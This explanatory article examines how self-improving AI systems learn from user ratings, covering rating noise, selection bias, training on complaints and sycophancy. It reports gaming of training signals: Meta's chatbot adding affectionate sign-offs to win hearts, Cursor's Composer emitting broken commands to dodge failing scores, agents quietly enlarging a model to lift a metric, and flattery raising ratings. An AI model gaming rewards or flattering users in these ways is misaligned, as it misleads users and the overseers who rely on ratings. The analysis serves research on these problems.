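# User ratings as the training signal for self-improving AI systems: noise, gaming and safeguards

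## How does a system come to rewrite itself from user ratings?

A self-improving AI system changes its own instructions, tools or internal parameters based on experience, without an engineer writing each change. Most such systems are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write code and operate other software. The experience can be a failed test or a crashed program, but often it is users' opinions, which cost little to collect. Users give explicit scores, called ratings, when they click a thumbs-up, give an answer four stars out of five or fill in a satisfaction score. They also thank an assistant, correct it or rephrase a question, and builders can treat these reactions as feedback too.

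Companies have long collected user ratings to find out how well a product is doing. A self-improving system also uses them as the basis for changing itself. This works only to the extent that ratings track true quality, meaning how well the system serves its purpose.

### From a click to a new version

A software company might use an AI assistant to answer support questions and have a few customers rate the answers. A component called the proposer, usually a language model itself, reads the conversations and ratings and writes an edit. The edit might be a new line in the assistant's instructions telling it to ask which version the customer has installed before suggesting a fix. The assistant now has two versions, the incumbent that customers are using and the candidate that contains the edit. A rule called the gate accepts or rejects the candidate. If the candidate is accepted, it becomes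 the new incumbent, the next customers rate its answers, and the cycle repeats. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving systems, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call this whole mechanism the "improver" and give it four jobs: proposing, evaluating, selecting and applying changes.

Ratings can enter this loop at either end, giving the proposer clues to what went wrong or the gate evidence that an edit helped. A misleading complaint that reaches the proposer produces a bad candidate. A sound gate can still reject that candidate, but a gate that relies on misleading ratings lets it through.

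Developers also differ in how much of the process they automate. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) uses comments from people and models to change an assistant's instructions, tools and routing. The developer can review each change before it goes in or let software merge and deploy it. An earlier OpenAI guide, *Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), has reviewers mark document summaries good or bad and add a comment. A button then produces a rewritten prompt. The guide advises stopping the revisions once more than 80% of outputs get positive feedback. Its fully automatic version replaces the reviewers with programmed graders and a language model acting as judge.

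### What an edit changes

Some edits change the harness, which is the text and code around the model, including its standing instructions, memory and tools. Others change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds.

People can read the edits a system makes to its harness, such as changes to its prompts or memory. *PFAgent* (2026) presents an assistant for engineers who analyse electricity grids. Its users flag errors in a feedback panel and note the cause, and the system turns verified failures and feedback into prompt rules that apply to every later session. Feedback can also change a system's memory. In an example from *Iterate Until Retrieved* (2026), a user marked an answer wrong and commented that only the Workspace Owner could reset another person's password. The comment became an entry that the assistant could look up when other users asked. To measure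 the effect of such entries, the researchers hid them from a random 20% of users for five days. Those users became 11.44% less likely to give a thumbs-up, which was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Even a significant result would have shown that users preferred the answers, but not that the entries were true.

People can't read a change to a model's weights as they would a change to written instructions. A company can save a copy of the old weights and go back to it, but it can't easily remove one bad thing the model learned and keep the rest.

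One common way to train a system on user ratings is to use a reward model, a second model that predicts the rating an answer would get. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta, where users can put a heart on the chatbot's messages. They trained a reward model on a million messages to estimate the chance of a heart, then trained the chatbot to score well on that estimate and on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

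KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does not need a separate reward model. It takes single answers labelled "desirable" or "undesirable" and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write the desirable ones and less likely to write the undesirable ones. The leading earlier methods needed someone to compare two answers to the same question, which users seldom do in ordinary use, but KTO can use a thumbs-up on a single answer as a label.

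*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a more cautious arrangement for a live chat product, in which a model that predicts thumbs-up helped choose which answers went into the training data. It calls the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning (training by reward) an open question. Cursor has gone further with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, runs the result through test suites and can release a new version every five hours.

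### Instruction-Level Weight Shaping

Costa, a support engineer at Adobe, combines nearly all of these parts in a system that uses star ratings to gate changes. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (Costa, 2025) treats an assistant's standing instructions as a kind of substitute for weights. Experience can adjust the instructions a little at a time, but people can still read them.

At first, the language model stays frozen, and the system changes only a stored bundle of instructions, user preferences and tools. Software assembles the prompt for each session from this bundle. When a session ends, a "Reflection Engine", the proposer in this design, reviews the transcript, tool logs and recent ratings, identifies what went well or badly, and drafts an edit with a written rationale. The edit must be typed, meaning that it is a specific command such as appending or modifying an instruction, creating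 or retiring a tool, or recording a preference. Because every command names what it changes, the software can log, display and reverse it.

The candidate goes live immediately, and users rate the sessions that follow from one to five stars. The gate accepts the edit if the average rating over a window of sessions is at least 0.05 stars higher than in the previous window and the increase is statistically significant. If the edit fails, the Reflection Engine can repair it once, and the repaired version goes through the same test. If that version also fails, the system returns to its last good state. Accepted edits go into a version history, where an administrator can veto them for a limited time. The system includes each veto in later reflection prompts so that the proposer does not keep suggesting the same idea.

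New tools carry their own risk because a model writes their code. Costa describes a sealed test environment for them with no network access, but only as a recommendation for production use. The prototype used a scan for dangerous commands and a separate working folder for each tool instead.

Once the accepted edits reach a set total size, the system trains what it has gathered into the model's weights, which is called distillation. It compiles a training set of questions and answers and weights each example by (r − 1)/4, where r is the number of stars. Five stars count as 1, three stars as 0.5, and one star as 0, so the model ignores one-star answers rather than training away from them. A wrong answer that its user rated five stars gets full weight. The system doesn't apply the averaging and significance testing that protect the instructions to these individual weights, and Costa's algorithm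 deploys the retrained model without another rating test. Costa gives no results for this process, so how well it works in practice is unknown.

### What the field study found

Costa tested the rest of the design in live support work on Adobe's commerce platform. Costa was the only operator, and the main measure was the number of tickets resolved. Working full time without any AI, Costa had averaged 50 a month, with a peak of 90 during a push to clear a backlog. In the first month with the tool, Costa resolved 120 while working only mornings. Costa also reports a more than sevenfold gain in tickets per hour, but that figure is based on two days of work.

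Over about 300 sessions, the system made 80 instruction updates. In the early phase, the operator rolled back around a quarter of the Reflection Engine's suggested changes. Costa reasonably takes this as a sign that most of the suggestions were good. It also means that star ratings were not the only check on the edits, because an expert was reading them and using judgement to reject some.

The most convincing episode in the study relied on an operator's correction, which explained why an answer was poor, as a star rating could not have done. The assistant had blamed scheduled background jobs for high memory use in a process that only serves web traffic, and the operator corrected it. The Reflection Engine turned the correction into a rule, and when Costa simulated the same problem in a new session, the assistant found the real cause in its first response.

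The study is weak evidence about learning from ratings because it has no control group. The baseline of 50 tickets a month was for work without any AI, so the rise to 120 combines the benefit of using a capable language model with any benefit from the edits. Separating the two would require a comparison with the same model using fixed instructions. Costa also reports that, as the instructions matured, the assistant's first suggestions on performance problems went from being helpful about two times in ten to solving the ticket nine times in ten. This is closer to the comparison needed, but the person judging the suggestions had built the system and knew which version was running.

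Costa also did not test the gate by itself. The paper does not give the ratings, the length of the window or how many edits the test rejected. With 80 updates in 300 sessions, there are on average fewer than four sessions per update, which is very few for any statistical test. Costa lists among the limitations that "noisy or gamed feedback can misguide edits".

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran a proper comparison in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*. They randomly split users between the old support assistant and a self-editing one for two weeks, and the new one raised the self-service rate on questions by 9.0 percentage points. But the trial tested several changes together, and their gate relied on automatic evaluators, so it cannot answer the question about ratings that Costa's study leaves open.

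### Why use ratings at all?

Where a computer can check the work, builders generally prefer the check. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had a model edit its own harness on programming and app-use tasks that end in a clear pass or fail. Their gate compared pass rates on two sets of tasks, one of which the proposer never learned from, and accepted an edit only if it lowered neither rate and raised at least one. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), an account of AI agents that improve search rankings, credits a single checkable number with letting the loop run without human approval at every step. (Even there, the agents sometimes raised the number with faulty code, for instance by quietly making the model bigger.)

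Much of what people want from an assistant can't be checked against a known answer. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) separates verifiable tasks, such as a sum, from subjective ones. For subjective tasks, the reward has to come from people or from models that stand in for them. A support reply, for example, has to be correct, fit the customer's problem, and make sense to someone who is already annoyed.

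Builders could pay experts for feedback instead. *AskALCF* (2026), a support system for users of supercomputers, takes corrections and written reasons from specialists and tests each edit against a fixed set of expert judgements. But experts are expensive, and users are already using the system. Users also know what they were trying to do, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Jackson and colleagues point out that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. However, each user gives little feedback. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test environment around this constraint, in which an assistant gets one attempt at each task and one piece of feedback, because real users judge the result they receive and move on.

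### Noise, bias and gaming

Ratings can mislead a self-improvement loop through noise, bias and gaming. Noise is random error, as when a diner takes a star off a restaurant because it rained on the walk there. Another diner's good mood will roughly cancel it. Bias is systematic error, so collecting more ratings doesn't remove it. If patients give a doctor who rightly refuses antibiotics for a cold lower scores than a colleague who prescribes them, a thousand more patients will repeat the error. Gaming is raising the score by means other than better work, as when a taxi driver asks every passenger for five stars before unlocking the doors. Raters can also game the score, as when a café owner's friends post glowing reviews.

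A little algebra shows why the difference matters to a gate. Write the average rating of a version as q + b + e, where q is the part that reflects true quality, b is the bias and e is the noise left over after averaging. When the gate compares a candidate with the incumbent, it sees

(difference in q) + (difference in b) + (difference in e).

We want to measure only the difference in q. The noise term shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of ratings, so four times as many ratings halve it. Waiting for more ratings and using a good statistical test can deal with noise. Jackson and colleagues found their signal so noisy that they needed large batches of data before they saw progress.

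The bias term does not shrink as the sample grows. If users are equally generous to both versions, it cancels, but an edit that changes the bias can distort the comparison. Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal even when it is right. A candidate that refuses less will gain on such a measure whether or not it is better, and a larger sample makes the gate more likely to accept it even when it is worse. Flattery can raise ratings in the same way, as OpenAI learned from an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The remedy has to come from outside the ratings, through another measure of quality or a correction for who rates and why.

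Errors from gaming change in response to the training loop. Each round of edits keeps whatever raised the score, so repeated selection tends to find any trick that raises it. When Han and colleagues pushed hard for hearts, the chatbot began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". At Cursor, the training code discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command, so the model could avoid a low score on a hard task by producing a broken command. Composer began to do this on tasks it was likely to fail, until the engineers counted broken commands as failures. An outside check made once, before the edits began, would have found neither problem, because neither existed yet. Checks for gaming therefore have to continue while the system changes, and someone has to close each loophole as it appears.

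## How much does a rating say about quality?

Most answers never get a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's programmers use. Over nine weeks, a sample of 372 programmers sent it about 36,000 messages and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of its replies, or 0.6%. At that rate, a team would need more than 160,000 answers to collect 1,000 ratings.

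Other products have the same problem. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's research assistant, left thumbs ratings on fewer than 2% of its reports. Clicks on the papers Asta had found were a better predictor than thumbs of whether a user would come back. Meta's users put a heart on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Asking users directly doesn't necessarily help. The film site MovieLens asked members on its homepage how much they expected to like particular films, and *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that 98.8% of three million prompts went unanswered.

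Nam and colleagues attribute the silence to people's reluctance to interrupt their work. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability matters most for a system that learns from ratings. People who can't check an answer can still rate it, but they are rating how convincing it looks. Nam and colleagues point out that a programmer can be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand and satisfied with one that is subtly wrong.

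### Who leaves a rating?

Ratings are not a random sample of users' opinions, because users choose whether to rate an answer, often for reasons related to how it turned out. A small sample can be informative if it is random, which is how pollsters can learn a lot about a country from a thousand people.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, cautions that people may click thumbs up or down mostly after very helpful or very bad exchanges. Reviews in online markets are often concentrated at the extremes too. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021), a study of sellers on the darknet markets Evolution and Agora, finds that buyers mostly leave perfect or very good reviews, sometimes very bad ones, and rarely anything in between. An edit to an AI system that turned thousands of mediocre answers into decent ones might barely show up in such ratings, because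 few people rate either kind.

Some groups of users also rate more harshly than others. *Working with AI* (2025) uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from Microsoft's Copilot to assess which kinds of work AI does well, but notes that people who do certain tasks may simply be more critical. It therefore adds a second measure, in which a language model classifies each conversation by whether the AI completed the task.

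People also tend to use what they expect to like. Chen and colleagues had data on how members expected to rate films they said they had not seen. Members went on to rate 10.2% of the films they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they expected to give one. Users of an AI assistant probably do the same. A lawyer who discovers that an assistant invents court cases will stop asking it for cases, and so will stop giving it low ratings for inventing them.

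### How the average can rise while quality stays the same

A hypothetical support assistant serves 20,000 new customers and 20,000 experienced ones every month. If everyone rated it, the new customers would give it 4.5 stars on average and the experienced ones, who ask harder questions, would give it 3.5, so the true average is 4.0. In March, 1% of each group leaves a rating. In April, the system adopts an edit that ends every answer with a cheerful request for feedback. The answers are no better, but more new customers leave ratings, while some experienced ones get annoyed and stop.

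| Month | Ratings from new customers | Ratings from experienced customers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 200, averaging 4.5 stars | 200, averaging 3.5 stars | 4.00 |
| April | 360, averaging 4.5 stars | 120, averaging 3.5 stars | 4.25 |

The average has risen by 0.25 stars, five times the gain that Costa's gate requires. A significance test wouldn't reveal the mistake. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one star, the standard error of the difference between these two months is only about 0.07 stars, so the increase looks like very strong evidence.

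The error follows a simple formula. Let p be the chance that a user leaves a rating, and y the rating that the user would give. Then

average of the collected ratings − true average = Cov(p, y) ÷ (average of p),

where Cov(p, y), the covariance, measures how strongly p and y rise and fall together. In April the covariance is 0.003 and the average response rate is 0.012, which gives the error of 0.25 stars.

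Sparse ratings are so fragile because the calculation divides by the response rate. In April, the two groups' response rates differ by just 1.2 percentage points. If about 60% of customers left ratings, the same difference would shift the average by only 0.005 stars.

A team that knows which customers are new can average each group's ratings separately and combine the averages in the groups' true proportions, which brings April's average back to 4.0. Chen and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method, estimating each film's chance of getting a rating and giving more weight to the rated films that had been unlikely to get one. The method works only if the decision to rate doesn't depend on the rating itself, once the analyst has accounted for everything on record. That condition fails when people rate an answer because it infuriated them. Randomly assigning users to the two versions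 doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it balances who uses each version but not who rates it.

### Would the same person give the same rating again?

Ratings would be noisy even if everybody left one. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, studied how inconsistently people rate films. Chen and colleagues later found 1,444 cases in the MovieLens data in which a member had rated the same film twice, typically about three years apart. The two ratings were identical in 49% of cases. Their correlation was 0.86, however, so people rarely went from loving a film to hating it. Some of the differences may reflect real changes in taste.

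*Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) describes an experiment in which people rated film trailers several times. Only 35% gave the same rating every time. About half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more.

This much inconsistency can change which system appears to be best. *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (2017) compared three recommender systems, programs that predict what people will like, using five rounds of trailer ratings. The same people rated the same trailers in every round, but the ranking changed between rounds, and one system could come out either best or worst. A gate that compares an incumbent with a candidate on a few dozen ratings could misrank them in the same way. This kind of error is mostly noise, so collecting more ratings reduces it.

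More ratings won't help if the meaning of the scale changes. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) reports that average ratings on an online labour market rose from below 4 stars to about 4.8 in nine years. This is probably because people came to give top marks for ordinary work. On Uber and Lyft, according to *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024), anything less than five stars puts a driver at risk of losing access to the platform. Riders who give five stars for an ordinary ride can't rate an excellent one any higher.

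Rating inflation may be milder for chatbots, since users have less reason to be generous when nobody's job depends on their rating. Even mild inflation is a reason not to compare this year's average with one from several years ago. The same review describes a randomised trial on a labour market in which more specific labels, such as "the best I have ever hired", made inflated ratings less common.

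### Reading users' reactions

Users who never click thumbs up or down still give feedback in their messages, for example by telling an assistant that it has edited the wrong file. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect sentiment in programmers' messages. It labelled about 7% of messages negative and 1% positive, and the combined rate of about 8% was more than 13 times the rate of thumbs ratings. When two of the researchers labelled 150 messages by hand, the model's label matched theirs 75% of the time.

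Estimates of how often people give feedback in conversation vary widely. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, just under 4% of which contained feedback. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, and found that 17% were negative and 1% positive. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found feedback in more than half of users' later messages.

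Much of this variation comes from what the researchers counted. Liu and colleagues counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback. Peng and colleagues treated a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement, and therefore as mildly positive. If someone receives a formula for counting the days in a year and asks, "What about leap years?", the question could count as negative under the first scheme and mildly positive under the second. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model learns from users' reactions, and the instructions for interpreting those reactions treat even thanks for the effort as unclear.

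### What users praise

Liu and colleagues studied two collections of conversations. WildChat came from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, and it contains a lot of everyday work. LMSYS came from a site where visitors test and compare anonymous models. The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first as positive feedback, one of four kinds of negative feedback, or no feedback. They found that positive feedback was rare, and then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label larger samples.

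In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, according to an automatic toxicity score. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, some users praised the model to encourage it to keep going during a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules.

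The researchers also scored requests on qualities such as specificity and complexity. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise had the lowest average score, at 0.18, against 0.31 for a random sample. In WildChat they had the highest, at 0.33 against 0.31, but that small lead came entirely from creativity. Training on praised answers would therefore give a model an odd selection of tasks to learn from. The scores measure only the requests, so they aren't evidence that users praised bad answers.

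These findings about praise are less reliable than they look, because GPT-4o-mini often mistook other messages for praise. In the conversations that the researchers had fully labelled by hand, only 26% of the messages it marked as positive were positive, compared with 62.5% in an easier set. The researchers saw the jailbreaks directly, but mislabelled messages could partly explain the small differences in average scores.

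### Does training on complaints help?

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new versions of answers that users had complained about, using either the original request alone or the request and the complaint. For comparison, it also wrote new answers to randomly chosen requests. The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each kind.

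GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers to the 80 fairly short questions in MT-Bench and to 500 longer, harder questions from WildBench. Higher scores are better, but the two tests use different scales.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench: random requests | MT-Bench: complaints used | WildBench: random requests | WildBench: complaints used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
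| Mistral, LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved scores in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and lowered them in all four on WildBench. The complaints themselves seem to have caused most of the WildBench drop. When GPT-4o-mini answered the requests that had drawn complaints without seeing the complaints, the WildBench scores stayed much closer to those for random requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to guess at unstated preferences, which works badly when a request already spells out what the user wants.

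Training with KTO, which ignores the content of the feedback, lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. Mistral's score barely changed with LMSYS data but rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with WildChat data.

### The case for user feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback is useful and that the usual way of grading answers hides its value. They asked a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, to revise answers that users had complained about, both with and without seeing the complaint. On 1,000 real complaints, the large model resolved the issue 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, compared with 53% and 26% for the small model.

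Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had resolved the issue. On the real complaints, it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). It also judged revisions by whether they did what the user asked, which gives an advantage to a model that has seen the complaint, and users are sometimes wrong.

The researchers therefore ran a cleaner experiment in which they knew the right answer. They had a model plant errors in good answers to hard questions, for instance by reversing a condition in code, and write a short user comment about each error. When the comment explained the fix, the large model's success rate rose from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 49% to 81%. The automatic check agreed well with people in this experiment (kappa 0.81).

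They also tried comments that only told the model it was wrong, which is about as much information as a thumbs-down contains. The large model's success rate rose by 3 points and the small model's by 10, roughly a third of the benefit of a full explanation. Costa's best episode, in which a written correction led to a lasting rule, fits this pattern.

When the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two revisions was better overall, it often chose the wrong one. In 215 real cases where the large model had resolved the complaint only after seeing it, Gemini preferred the revision that resolved the complaint just 34% of the time. In such cases with planted errors, it chose correctly 55% of the time. Revisions written without feedback made more changes to style, and Gemini seems to have favored that polish.

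The judge's mistakes may come from gaps in the model's own knowledge. When Gemini 3 Flash acted as the judge, it was 72% accurate on errors it had been unable to fix without help, compared with 88% on errors it could fix alone. This makes it harder to replace users with an AI judge, because the judge is least accurate where the user knows something the model doesn't.

### How much do the two studies disagree?

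The papers by Don-Yehiya and colleagues and Liu and colleagues conflict less than their titles suggest. The first measured whether a complaint helps a model fix the answer it refers to, while the second measured whether training on many such fixes helps a model answer new questions. A comment can be useful for fixing an answer but useless for training. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the comment helps the model correct the recipe, but the model shouldn't conclude that everyone wants vegan pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed comments like this before their test and kept only 47.9% of the feedback.

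Both teams also found that automatic scoring tends to favour answers written without the feedback. In Liu and colleagues' LMSYS data, a reward model scored the revision that used the user's complaint higher only 19% of the time when the complaint was left out of the model's input, and 48% of the time when it was included.

The two teams disagree about why training on feedback gave poor results. Liu and colleagues blame noise in the feedback, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the graders. The planted errors show that graders do miss genuine corrections. But bad grading can't easily explain everything, because GPT-4 graded both of Liu and colleagues' tests and judged the models trained on complaints better in most of the MT-Bench comparisons. GPT-4 may have been less reliable on WildBench's harder questions. Someone could test these explanations by training a model on the filtered feedback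 and grading it on questions with known answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their result to hold for training, but they tested only revisions.

### Turning conversations into a reward

Peng and colleagues came closest to such a test when they trained a reward model, WildReward, on user reactions in WildChat. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to sort the reactions into five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. They told it to choose the neutral level unless it had strong evidence for another, then discarded the neutral cases, which left about 186,000 labelled answers. WildReward learned to predict the label from the conversation and the answer.

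They then used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Llama wrote eight answers to each request, WildReward scored them, and the training pushed Llama towards the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest. Llama's score rose from 83.6% to 87.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 49.6% to 51.6% on MATH-500, a harder set. These gains are modest, but the problems have known answers, so the gains can't come from a judge preferring polished writing. The same training with a conventional reward model raised the GSM8K score to 86.7% but left the MATH-500 score almost unchanged, at 49.4%.

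This is good evidence that reactions contain usable information about quality, at least after heavy filtering. Some of that information may have come from gpt-oss-120b, which read the conversations to label them. Reward models also did better when the same amount of reaction data came from ten times as many people, which is a reason to worry about systems that learn from a few enthusiastic raters.

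In Peng and colleagues' data, some users also complained when the model rightly refused a request, much as Meta's users withheld hearts from such responses. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b to find these unjustified complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. The smaller version of WildReward scored 90.4% with the corrections and 28.5% without them on a test of whether it prefers a refusal when a request is harmful.

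The corrections also made the reward model worse at judging harmless requests, where it should rate a helpful answer above a refusal. Its score on these fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. WildReward had originally learned from its users that refusing is nearly always bad, but after the corrections it too often rated refusals above good answers.

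## Why do ratings reward agreeable answers?

Users who give a thumbs-down to a justified refusal are marking it down for being unwelcome. The same can happen whenever the right answer isn't the one the user hoped for. Someone who has quarrelled with a sister might ask a chatbot who was in the wrong. If the chatbot takes their side, they feel better at once. If it suggests an apology, any benefit will come days or weeks after they have rated the answer. They also have no easy way to check the verdict, so their rating mostly reflects how the answer felt to read.

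Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If agreeable answers get even slightly better ratings, a system that learns from ratings can become sycophantic without anybody intending it.

### How a small preference grows

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a large change in a model's behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens in training that pushes a model towards answers with high reward but penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

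Take a question that contains a mistaken belief. Before training, a hypothetical model goes along with the mistake in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the other 80%. Raters who see one answer of each kind choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. A standard reward model converts that preference into a difference in score of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2 points. If nothing else about the answers affects the reward, the result of Shapira and colleagues reduces to

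odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^β,

where β is the strength of the push towards high reward.

| Strength of training (β) | Answers that go along with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The raters are just as biased in the last row as in the first, but the rows differ in how strongly training optimizes for their biased ratings.

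A model that almost never agrees with users' mistakes is harder to make agreeable. If it starts by agreeing in one answer out of 1,000, a β of 10 raises that only to about seven in 1,000. The average reward can also favour correcting the user if raters strongly prefer the correction in a few pairs of answers, even when they mildly prefer agreement in most pairs.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or an unjustified challenge to the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that didn't, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the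 number of candidates grew, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. Optimising for human preferences can therefore also make a model more truthful.

In principle, subtracting 0.2 points from every answer that endorses the mistake would exactly cancel the effect in the example above. But this correction requires identifying which beliefs are mistaken, and ratings don't contain that information.

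### What people choose

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people prefer answers that agree with the user, using data that Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. Crowdworkers had chosen between pairs of answers, and the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6%. People also favoured truthful answers.

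The same researchers tested how well people resist a persuasive falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions, had a model write thousands of answers agreeing with each, and kept the answer that a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) scored highest. Crowdworkers with no internet access compared it with an answer that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong. They usually picked the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. These crowdworkers hadn't asked the question themselves, so their mistakes probably came from failing to recognise the falsehood rather than from hurt pride.

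People also like being told they behaved well. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that was randomly assigned either to take their side or not. Participants whose chatbot took their side rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also became more convinced they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

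On a five-star scale, the difference in ratings would be about 0.3 stars, six times the gain Costa's gate requires. A gate that compared these two chatbots on ratings alone would select the more flattering one.

But the experiment probably overstates what a real system would gain by flattering its users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in a preprint that they told the second chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few products would do that, and a chatbot that tactfully raised the other person's point of view might lose less in ratings. Also, nobody knew who had been in the wrong in these conflicts, so some of the people who felt vindicated may have been right. The other two experiments avoided this problem by using invented or borrowed dilemmas in which an online community had judged the person to be at fault. Participants imagined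 themselves in that person's place and again rated the approving answers higher.

Real thumbs ratings show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* analyses more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude. The researchers used a classifier to find conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The same was true when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs during the conversation. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the model's words against their own values, probably because many of those users had noticed the harm and said in the conversation that they regretted what they did.

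These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers by its score barely changed the share that took over the user's judgement. The preference model was therefore less biased than the raw thumbs ratings suggest, but it did not correct the problem.

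### When agreement is the right answer

Agreeing with users is often correct, so a preference for agreement isn't always a preference for flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them, then checked three sets of human choices. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

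| Data | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the part of a user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a site for comparing models | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues studied, much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation, that people generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter, is too simple.

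Their results are less comforting for a system that learns from its own users. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three datasets to product ratings, and its voters strongly favoured answers that supported invalid moral claims. Their overall preference for agreement also rose from 7.8% for low-stakes claims to 16.3% for high-stakes ones. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that the bias would be worst when the same person asks the question and rates the answer, because people tend to side with themselves. The Chatbot Arena results fit this conjecture but don't properly test it, because the three datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions to raters.

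If users are right most of the time and reward the model for saying so, it may learn to agree with them even when they are wrong. This can happen even when the agreement they reward is warranted.

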